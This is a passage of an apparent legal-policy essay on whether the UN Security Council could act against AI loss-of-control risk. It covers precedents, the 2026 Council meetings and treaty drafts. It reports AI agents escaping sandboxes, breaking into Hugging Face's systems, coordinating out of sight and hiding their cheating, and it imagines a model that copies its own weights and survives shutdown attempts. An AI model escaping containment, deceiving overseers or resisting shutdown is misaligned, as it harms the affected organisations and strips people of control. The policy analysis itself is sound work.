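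NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 fitted neither exception. Serbian forces were attacking ethnic Albanians in its province of Kosovo, and in September 1998 the Council found in resolution 1199 that the worsening situation threatened peace in the region. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council demanded an end to the repression but did not authorise anyone to enforce the demand. After peace talks failed, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999, until it agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo.

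Two days into the campaign, Russia proposed a draft resolution demanding that the bombing stop, which was defeated by 12 votes to 3. In June the Council placed Kosovo under UN administration and authorised an international force, with NATO at its core, to keep order there. A government may decline to condemn an act that it thinks unlawful, and the June resolution authorised what was to happen next but did not address the bombing. The votes therefore do not necessarily amount to approval after the fact, though NATO's defenders sometimes treat them that way.

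The best-known defence came from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, set up by Sweden's prime minister and chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. In 2000 it concluded that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate", illegal because the Council had not authorised it, but legitimate because governments had exhausted diplomacy and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's population from a long period of oppression. So that governments would not keep breaking the law for good causes, the commission proposed conditions for future interventions, including grave and continuing abuses and a reasonable chance of success, and hoped states would write them into law.

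One objection is that NATO decided for itself that its intervention was legitimate, when that decision should have been made by others. It could have sought the General Assembly's support, since nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly under the Uniting for Peace resolution. But United Nations University notes that nobody invoked the resolution over the campaign. NATO may have doubted that it would get a two-thirds majority. In 2000 a summit of developing countries rejected any right of humanitarian intervention, saying that it had no basis in the Charter.

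Critics also dispute the results. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. Serbian forces drove out more than 800,000 Kosovo Albanians, most of them after the bombing began, although nearly all returned within months of the war's end. Russia has also used the precedent. President Putin cited the bombing of Belgrade in his 2022 speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine.

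The commission's moral case is strong, but it depended on abuses that everyone could see. A coalition that used force to prevent a predicted catastrophe, such as one caused by AI, could not point to victims. No court has settled the legal question. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction. Al-Jbori argues that each crisis the Council fails to resolve makes the next unilateral action easier to justify. Russia's use of Kosovo as a precedent fits that argument, though governments also used force without the Council's permission in decades when it was working better.

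### Self-defence and the timing of a threat

Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state needs no permission to defend itself, but it must immediately report the measures it takes to the Council. Allies may help if the victim asks. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The response must also be necessary and proportionate.

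The dispute is over what a state may do before it is attacked. The usual test comes from an incident in December 1837, when the steamboat *Caroline* was carrying supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels in British-ruled Canada. British forces crossed the river at night, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls, killing at least one American. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and argued that it had met it.

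Lawyers call force against an imminent attack *anticipatory* self-defence, and force against a danger that may develop later *preventive* self-defence. Opponents of both rely on the words "if an armed attack occurs". Supporters of anticipatory force reply that the "inherent" right of self-defence, including Webster's test, existed before 1945 and that the Charter left it unchanged. They add that it would be absurd to make a government wait to be hit by missiles it can see being prepared for launch. In 2004 a panel of experts advising the Secretary-General accepted anticipatory force when nothing else would avert the attack. The panel's view seems the better one, although many governments still reject it.

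Supporters of preventive force argue that some weapons leave no time to react once an attack is imminent. The American government made this case in 2002, before it invaded Iraq, and proposed adapting the idea of imminence to terrorists and hidden weapons. The UN panel answered that a state with good evidence of a distant danger has time to take it to the Council, and that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". If the Council refused, the panel thought, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence or containment. This assumes that the danger will become visible again before it is too late, which may not be true of every technology. But a right to preventive force would be easy to abuse, since almost any state can describe a rival's programme as a future threat.

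The Council faced such a case in 1981. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel argued that Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs and that a later strike would have spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had reported no diversion of nuclear material.

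On 19 June all 15 Council members voted for resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Members had different reasons. Britain's ambassador, using Webster's language, denied that there had been any instant or overwhelming need. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The resolution is therefore good authority against preventive force, but it does not settle whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent.

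Israel suffered little for the strike. The resolution held that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions, because the United States would have vetoed them. It is doubtful that the strike worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that it pushed Iraq into a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

The Council has not repeated its condemnation in similar cases. As Al-Jbori points out, it made no determination about the strikes that began the wider war with Iran in 2026. The United States was one of the attackers and holds a veto, so the Council's silence is weak evidence that the law has changed. A government that bombed a foreign data centre because of what a model might do later would still be making Israel's 1981 argument, but about something that is not a weapon in the ordinary sense.

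### Treaties with their own trigger

A treaty binds only its parties, but they can agree in advance that a majority vote, an inspector's finding or a specified event will bring duties and penalties into force, even for a party that objects at the time. The Council can impose such measures only if no permanent member vetoes them.

The Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact among the United States and Latin American states, lets two-thirds of its parties order all of them to break diplomatic relations or cut off trade with a state. The only measure a party may refuse is the use of its own armed forces. In 1963 Venezuela found a cache of weapons on its coast and accused Cuba of supplying them to rebels. In July 1964 the parties voted 15 to 4 to cut diplomatic ties, most trade and sea transport with Cuba. Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay voted no, but all except Mexico complied within weeks. Mexico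 kept its embassy open, and the other parties did not punish it.

Removing the sanctions proved harder than imposing them. By 1974 a majority wanted to end them, but the vote of 12 to 3, with six abstentions, fell short of the required two-thirds. A minority could therefore keep the sanctions in place, much like the reverse veto that kept Iraq under embargo. A year later the parties agreed to let each government decide for itself.

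Some treaties make action the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a surprise inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No permanent member of the Security Council could block it alone. Yet no party has ever demanded one, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. If action depends on one government being willing to accuse another, it may never happen.

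Treaty members can also put pressure on outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its parties from trading those chemicals with states that had not joined. That gave outsiders a reason to join, and eventually every UN member did. The trade ban suited products that crossed borders and had a limited number of manufacturers. The parties can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds the minority, though in practice they have worked by consensus.

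The usual weakness of arms-control treaties is that parties can withdraw, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Most require only a few months' notice. A longer notice period, or penalties that continue after withdrawal, would discourage parties from leaving but would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who can start it | Who can block it | Whom it binds | What enforces it |
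|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council order under Chapter VII | Any Council member, by proposing a draft | One permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their yes votes | All UN members | Sanctions or authorised force |
| Assembly emergency session | Nine Council members or 97 UN members | More than a third of the states voting yes or no | Nobody, except on the UN's own budget and bodies | Whatever governments choose to do |
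| Coalition without authorisation | Any group of willing states | Nobody formally | Only its own members, so far as they agree | Trade measures, or force that is normally illegal |
| Self-defence | The state under attack, with any allies it asks for help | The Council, if no permanent member objects | Nobody | The defenders' armed forces |
| Treaty with its own trigger | Whoever the treaty names | Depends on the treaty's voting rule | Parties only | Agreed penalties and limits on trade with outsiders |

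Governments can combine these routes. In December 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, the United States cut off its own trade with China. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended that all states stop sending China arms, oil and other strategic goods, and most American allies did so to some degree. The recommendation was not binding, but it gave reluctant governments a more respectable reason to join the embargo than American pressure. The same approach could help the few countries that make advanced chips restrict their sale. But states that rejected the recommendation could still supply chips, just as the Soviet Union rejected the 1951 recommendation and went on supplying China.

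## Could losing control of AI be a threat to the peace?

The Security Council has held meetings about AI since July 2023, but it has apparently never adopted a resolution on AI itself or determined that AI threatens the peace. The closest it has come to a shared position is a statement its president issued on 21 October 2024 with every member's agreement. According to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), the members agreed to pay more systematic attention to scientific and technological developments so far as they affect peace and security. Switzerland and other members also wanted the Secretary-General to follow up with written analysis, but the Council did not agree to this.

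### Meetings without a decision

Britain organised the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. At the meeting, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China's metaphor was closer to a concern about losing control of AI than the American warning, which was about what people might do with it, but the metaphor did not commit China to a position.

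The United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Secretary of State Antony Blinken, whose government left office a month later, told the Council that AI could threaten international peace and security, for example through cyberattacks and surveillance (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

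South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting in September 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had led an international scientific report on AI safety, told members that AI might eventually operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. He also asked for technology to verify agreements on AI, because countries that do not trust each other will need to check, according to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. Russia questioned what AI as a general theme had to do with the Council's mandate.

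Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two thirds of them in the "Arria formula", an informal format that produces no decisions. It attributes the informality partly to the subject's political sensitivity. AI has no agenda item of its own and no regular reporting cycle, so the Council meets on it only when a member wants to. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, but these were only four of the Council's fifteen members.

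The Council discussed AI more often in the autumn of 2026. It held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI on 2 September and a briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, as Global Issues reports, and an open debate followed on 24 November.

At that debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight. But he linked these to a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, both created by the General Assembly. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council it had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace and security. He singled out three dangers: AI in warfare, AI-driven falsehoods,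 and an uncontrolled race among companies and governments. He did not list a system escaping its developers, though a race would make that more likely.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its September presidency of the Council to arrange the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The speakers were Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

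Bengio said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped containment that summer, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that these acts "would be crimes if committed by a human". He wanted governments to license frontier AI, agree on a common definition of an AI incident and set up a shared system for reporting incidents. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevented them from slowing down, and said they could do so.

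Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

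Amodei said badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier systems and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for telling each other about incidents that matter to global security.

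Delangue, who ran the company hit by the summer's best-known attack, was the least inclined to talk about catastrophe. He warned against science-fiction imagery and described the biggest risk as an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do and wanted wider use of open-source AI.

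All four wanted better reporting of incidents. None of them, in these accounts, asked the Council for a determination or a binding order. Altman came closest to describing a halt, since he said a company that lacked the evidence would have to stop building. But he presented this as a principle for companies, and the hard question is who decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

France raised loss of control at the Council, but its legal case for discussing AI there was mostly about misuse. It argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. That argument is sound, because the Council already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat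 to the peace. But it would not cover an AI system that stopped obeying its developers when nobody was using it as a weapon.

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, gives the fullest account of the permanent members' positions. It paraphrases the speeches, so the wording below is approximate, except for the American quotation, which comes from the Center on International Cooperation.

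| Member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | AI capabilities should advance in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. States should write common rules within the UN and create a global governance mechanism. |
| United Kingdom | Governments must make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must guard better against accidents. The benefits depend on having regulation in place. |
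| China | Countries should cooperate more closely and give development and security equal weight. |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to press pause. International dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". |
| Russia | People must keep control of what AI does, but each state should decide on the controls nationally. Any dialogue should be between governments, inclusive and based on consensus. |

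President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Accepting a Chapter VII order would go much further, since China could take part in most UN oversight on terms it had agreed to.

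Paige found that China was the member most likely to call a matter internal, but on AI the United States is the main defender of its own freedom to decide at home, and Russia's position is similar. If a draft determination about frontier AI in general had come to a vote that day, at least one of the two would very probably have vetoed it. Their speeches are weaker evidence of how they would vote on a particular emergency, because governments that dislike a general rule sometimes accept action on one case, as Russia did on Lake Chad four years before it vetoed the climate draft.

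### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The Charter does not prevent the Council from treating a loss of control of AI as a threat to the peace. Security Council Report describes the Charter as "technology-neutral", because its main provisions on peace and security concern effects and not the means that cause them. Like the Tadić judges, Security Council Report regards a finding under Article 39 as largely political. A real incident is therefore best judged by the features that Council members have looked for in the past: an effect across borders, gravity, a danger that is close enough, and an identifiable source.

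In July 2026, OpenAI was internally evaluating AI agents in sandboxes, closed test environments meant to isolate them from outside systems. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took over five days. The UN's scientific panel published its own account as the General Assembly opened in September, describing a swarm of agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

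The cross-border element is weak. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and an attack by one American company's software on another is ordinarily a matter for American law. Developers all over the world use Hugging Face, so a compromised model there could have spread harm to many countries. But that harm was only a possibility, and the Council has usually looked for refugees, weapons or fighters that had crossed a border or were about to.

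A better case on this point emerged on the day of the Council's meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Software from one country had entered the systems of another country's government. Australia could have brought this to the Council under Article 35, as any UN member can. Under Article 34, the Council may also investigate any situation that might lead to "international friction", a much lower threshold than a threat to the peace. However, a permanent member can veto an investigation.

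The break-in was not nearly grave enough to count as a threat to the peace. It involved none of the violence by which the United States usually judges gravity. Nobody is known to have died, and no government lost control of anything it needed to function. Five days of unauthorised activity on a company's servers is alarming mainly for what it suggests about later, more capable systems.

Imminence is harder to judge. The attack was over long before the Council met, but similar incidents kept happening. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The incidents are evidence that the dangers are real, because they show that companies'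 containment fails repeatedly. That is a present fact of the sort that was missing in the case of Franco's Spain in 1946. However, the incidents do not establish when the next failure will happen or that it will be catastrophic.

The source, on the other hand, is very clear. OpenAI acknowledged what its agents had done, and the American government has the legal power to regulate the company. Ordinarily this would help the sponsors of a finding, because the Council would know whom to address. But here the Council would have to address the United States, which can veto the draft.

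The break-in in the summer of 2026 therefore falls well short of the situations the Council has found to be threats in the past, mostly because its effects were limited. The sponsor of a draft resolution about a later and worse incident could still cite it in the preamble as evidence that the danger had a history, much as the Council mentioned South Africa's attacks on its neighbours when it found that the country's arms purchases were a threat.

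### A system that copies itself

Suppose that a frontier model obtains its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and installs copies of itself on rented or stolen computers in six countries. When a data centre deletes one copy, another replaces it elsewhere. The developer has tried and failed to shut the system down.

The problem is now inherently international, because each government can switch off only the machines on its own territory, and the system keeps running as long as one country is slow, unable or unwilling to act. A duty on every state would therefore have an obvious purpose, as it does for smuggling under resolution 1540. It would not have had one in July 2026, when two companies in one country could resolve the matter.

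The gravity of the threat would depend on what the copies did. If they only used up computing power and ran up bills, several members would reasonably call it a very large computer crime. If they interfered with hospitals, power grids or military communications, the comparison with Ebola would be fair, because they would already be doing serious harm, spreading, and not responding to threats. The case would be harder to make if the system had so far done nothing except survive. Sponsors would have to argue that a capable system nobody can shut down is a grave threat in itself, and the Council has no precedent for that. The closest is its treatment of weapons build-ups, where it acted on the capability before anyone used it.

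Nobody could call such a danger a mere forecast, at least. The copies would exist, and engineers could count some of them.

Investigators might soon establish which company had trained the model, but sanctions on that company would not restore control of the model. The Council could still find a threat to the peace, as it did over Ebola, for which nobody was to blame. It would direct its orders at the governments of the countries where the computers running the model were located. Large models need specialised chips that only certain data centres have, which would make the computers easier to find, though smaller or compressed copies could run on more ordinary machines.

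Article 41 would probably be enough for the Council to order states to find and disconnect the copies, and to make computing providers check who their customers are. The measures it lists include interrupting "other means of communication", and Security Council Report says lawyers have cited these words to support measures against digital networks. It is less certain that the Council could authorise one government to disable copies inside another country by hacking. Article 42 provides for action by "air, sea, or land forces". Read literally, this excludes cyber operations, although some lawyers think the article's purpose allows them.

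The permanent members would also have less reason to block action, since none of them would control the system and any of them might be its next victim. That could change quickly if one of them suspected that the escape was staged and the system was really a rival's weapon, or if the developer's own government hoped to recover the model and keep it. Even a unanimous finding that the system threatened the peace would not require a halt to AI development. The Council could order every state to hunt for the system without stopping companies from training new ones. To win a halt, the sponsors would have to persuade members that continued training was also a threat, and a government could sincerely accept that the escaped system was a threat without accepting this.

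### The objections

Sceptics' best argument against any finding made today is that the harm is speculative. Experts who spoke to the Council on 23 September disagreed on how to describe the danger. Bengio called it an unprecedented threat, while Delangue warned against fear-based narratives. The Council's practice only partly supports the sceptics. It acted on South Africa's arms purchases and on nuclear terrorism before anyone had used the weapons in question, but its members already knew what those weapons could do. Nobody has comparable knowledge about loss of control, and such knowledge may come only after a serious case. Security Council Report notes that the risks of a new technology may become clear only once it is deployed at scale, when they are harder to contain. This is a good reason to prepare in advance, but it does not settle whether a government that doubts the danger should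 vote for a finding.

The threat would come from a private firm, which poses only a small legal obstacle. The Council deals with states, but it can order governments to police private actors, as it did in resolution 1540. Politics is a larger obstacle, because these firms are among the most valuable companies in the United States and China.

Attribution is a more technical problem. Attackers hide behind proxy servers and false locations, the evidence is scattered across several countries, and finding the computer does not reveal who gave the order. Governments also hesitate to accuse each other in public without strong proof. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes a Council that was designed for "identifiable actors, attributable conduct" and now has to deal with anonymous attacks.

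Knowing who is responsible matters a great deal if the Council wants to punish somebody, or if a state wants to claim self-defence. It matters much less for a determination, because Article 39 requires the Council to find that a threat exists, not who caused it. In the Hugging Face case, the company responsible came forward. False claims may be a harder problem than unknown attackers. A government that had used AI to attack a rival on purpose could say that it had lost control of the system, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. In November, Guterres warned that AI must not become a "convenient alibi" on the battlefield, and governments could use the same excuse here.

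Russia's preferred objection is that other UN bodies are better placed than the Security Council. It has long argued that the General Assembly should be the main forum for cyber threats, and the Assembly has done far more of the work on them. Its processes have produced eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and 121 states had named contact points for cyber incidents by January 2026. A permanent body called the Global Mechanism has since taken over and held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

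The objection is persuasive for general rules about AI, because every state has a seat in the Assembly and states are more likely to keep rules they helped write. But the norms are voluntary and mostly concern what governments do with computers, or knowingly let others do from their territory. They barely cover an American company that accidentally loses control of its own product. Moving a subject out of the Council also doesn't guarantee progress. In November 2026, around 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to open negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

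The Council can also work with a specialised body, as it did with the IAEA on Iran and the WHO on Ebola. If a runaway AI system were spreading, engineers and specialised agencies would have to work out how to stop it, but only the Council could oblige every government to follow their instructions.

### Who would tell the Council

The Council would currently have trouble knowing whether such a system existed, according to both of the main 2026 studies of the Council and technology. Security Council Report finds that members lack a single body of analysis on how new technologies affect peace and security, because the work is scattered among UN bodies that each cover one technology or sector. The Center on International Cooperation lists five gaps. The first is the lack of structured access to technical expertise, and another is that the implications of AI for determinations under Article 39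 remain "underdeveloped". The Council has repeatedly called AI important but has not discussed what AI would have to do to count as a threat to the peace.

The two studies recommend similar, modest remedies. Security Council Report proposed an informal expert group on technology, and one met eight months later. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the permanent members don't agree enough to create a new formal body, so it suggests using the Council's existing machinery to hold regular briefings on AI and clarify how AI relates to Article 39. It also expects members to resist rules on military AI more than the use of AI in the UN's own peace operations. These proposals seem realistic, but the Council could take up easier work, such as better software for peacekeepers, and count that as progress on rules for military AI.

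The Center on International Cooperation is more optimistic about the debates. It argues that when states keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the Assembly, they help to form customary law, which binds states without a treaty. This may happen slowly for the use of force, but it is much less likely for limits on developing AI. Customary law forms only when states act in a certain way and believe that the law requires it, and the United States has used the same debates to say that it accepts no such law.

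The most promising source of advice is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to give all countries the same evidence. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its 40 members in February 2026, while 117 states voted in favour. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, which avoids some disputes but would be a problem if an escaped system came from a defence laboratory.

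The panel has already given governments an account of the Hugging Face break-in that did not come from either company. It could also work out a common definition of an AI incident, as Bengio asked, and a scale of severity, so that members would not have to argue about terms during a crisis. Most importantly, it could specify in advance which observations would show that people had lost control of a system, such as copies running on machines without the owners' authorisation, or more than one failed shutdown. With such criteria, the Council would still have to decide whether the facts amounted to a threat to the peace, but it would have fewer other questions to argue about.

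Getting this advice to the Council would not be difficult. An invitation to brief members is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it, and Bengio has already spoken at two of the Council's meetings on AI. Convincing members would be harder. Bengio has a public position on how governments should treat AI companies, which a hostile member could use to dismiss the panel as an advocate. Paige's cases also suggest that the permanent members feel free to ignore expert advice when they dislike its implications.

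The panel's greatest weakness is that it has no right to enter a data centre or see a company's records, whereas IAEA inspectors can enter declared nuclear sites and take measurements. The panel could describe the July break-in because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published a good deal about it. If a developer lost control of a system and kept quiet, the panel would have nothing to assess until the victims noticed. Proper incident reporting, which all four speakers requested in September, therefore matters more for Article 39 than anything else they asked for.

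## Should an AI halt run through the Council or around it?

If governments learned from reliable incident reports that a laboratory had lost control of a system, somebody would have to order training to stop. The Security Council is only one candidate. Researchers have drafted treaties that would provide for a halt, and others expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The United States and China have agreed to set up a line to warn each other about AI incidents, and Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt common principles.

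### The case for the Council

The argument for using the Council depends on five claims: a halt must bind states that would not join a treaty, only Chapter VII can bind them, the permanent members would agree to use it, the Council would act in time, and governments and companies would then comply.

The need to bind unwilling states grows over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries paused together and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a halt. The paper also cites a trend in which the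 computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, training that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 41. An agreement between two countries might therefore hold for a year or two, but MIRI thinks a halt may have to last decades, and by then it would have to cover nearly everyone.

Only the Council can impose such a legal duty on a state that refuses to join a treaty, but governments can keep a country from training large models without imposing one. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. If the governments with power over these companies blocked sales, they could hold back most states outside the treaty without a resolution. They could not recall chips already sold, and the states cut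 off might complain that the ban broke trade agreements. A Council order under Chapter VII would strengthen the ban by overriding those agreements.

The Council's reach also has a gap because Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it admits inspectors although it has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

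The argument fails, at least for now, because the permanent members do not agree on a halt. In September 2026 the United States told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. A disaster could change both positions, but a halt ordered afterward would come too late to prevent that disaster.

The Council's speed depends on that agreement too, as its very different responses to Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait showed. An AI halt also raises a problem of timing. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must halt AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. But the evidence of present danger most likely to persuade the Council, such as copies of a model running on stolen computers, would appear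 only after the best time for a halt had passed.

Most companies would probably comply with a Council order to halt, because they are subject to national law and large training runs are hard to hide. Governments are less dependable, as shown by the slow progress on resolution 1540 and Russia's rejection of the restored sanctions on Iran. The Council also has no inspectors for data centres. If the United States and China wanted a halt, they could police most frontier developers at home and press other countries to follow, but if either resented the order, nobody else could force that country to comply.

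### The case against

Opponents of the Council route argue that the Council cannot order a halt because the United States and China host the leading AI developers, and each would use its veto to protect its own industry.

The facts about the developers and the veto are clearly right, but the prediction that both governments would use the veto is less certain. A government that would block a permanent ban might accept a six-month freeze that also covered its rival, or abstain and let the order pass. An American veto is likely now, but it would be much less certain if an escaped model had shut down American hospitals.

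Supporters of the Council reasonably reply that no halt works without those two countries anyway. A treaty they refused to sign would not restrain them, and the General Assembly can only make recommendations. Their vetoes therefore add no obstacle, because a halt that either country opposes would fail by every route.

But the Council also gives a veto to Russia, France and Britain. A halt could work for some time without their help, yet any of them could block the resolution or demand concessions for letting it through. Those concessions need not involve AI, and Russia might ask for relief from the sanctions over Ukraine. Side disputes have already delayed the appointment of committee chairs and a resolution on Covid-19.

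How much these extra vetoes matter depends on what the three governments want. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, and both called for stronger AI safety measures in September. Russia is the main worry, though it might welcome a halt that kept American and Chinese companies from pulling further ahead of Russian ones.

Avoiding the Council reduces the number of governments that can tie a halt to unrelated demands, but the United States and China still bring many disputes of their own into two-way talks. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit in Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit also covered coal purchases, tariffs, fentanyl and Iran, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

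### An illustration: five vetoes or two

Suppose each of the five governments with a veto has a 0.1 probability of objecting to a halt, and each decides independently. The probability that all five accept is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If only two governments had to accept, the probability would be 0.9², or 81%. The 0.1 is invented to show the effect of adding vetoes.

Real governments do not decide independently. China often joined Russia's vetoes on Syria, and if the United States and China both wanted a halt, the other three permanent members would find it harder to refuse. When governments tend to object together, each extra veto reduces the chance of agreement by less. In the extreme case, where either all five object or none do, the five accept 90% of the time, as often as two would.

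A government can also be less likely to object when others do. It may object because its rival is in favour, or hold out because everyone else has agreed and its vote has become valuable. If each government has a 0.1 chance of objecting and no two ever object on the same occasion, all five accept 50% of the time and a pair accepts 80% of the time. Depending on how objections are related, the chance that all accept can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90% for five governments, but only from 80% to 90% for two.

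It is also unrealistic to assume that all five permanent members are equally likely to object, because most of the burden of a halt would fall on the United States and China. If each of those two objected half the time and the other three still objected 10% of the time, independently, the two would agree in 25% of cases and all five in about 18%. The other three vetoes would still make agreement less likely, but the main obstacle would be getting the United States and China to agree, which every route requires.

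### What the treaty drafts would do

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would regulate models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Earlier proposals had set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

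AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set the threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during training. If they decided a model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Strictly, it would pause only the model that failed, so drafters who wanted one failure to stop all frontier training would need to add a clause.

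The Council has no part in this scheme. Scholefield and colleagues say that the United States and China would have to join, but they set no rule for what happens if the institutes disagree. This gap is serious because the deepest tests need secret information, and an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other institutes would have to trust its results, so a government could quietly block a pause if its own institute reported nothing wrong. In early 2025, China did not have a single official institute that could represent it.

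The institutes would also have only weak tests for judging risk. Britain's institute has said that present tests cannot certify a system as safe. It is easier to confirm that people have already lost control of a system, for example by finding a model running on machines whose owners never authorised it. A trigger based on events like that would be harder to dispute, but it would come later.

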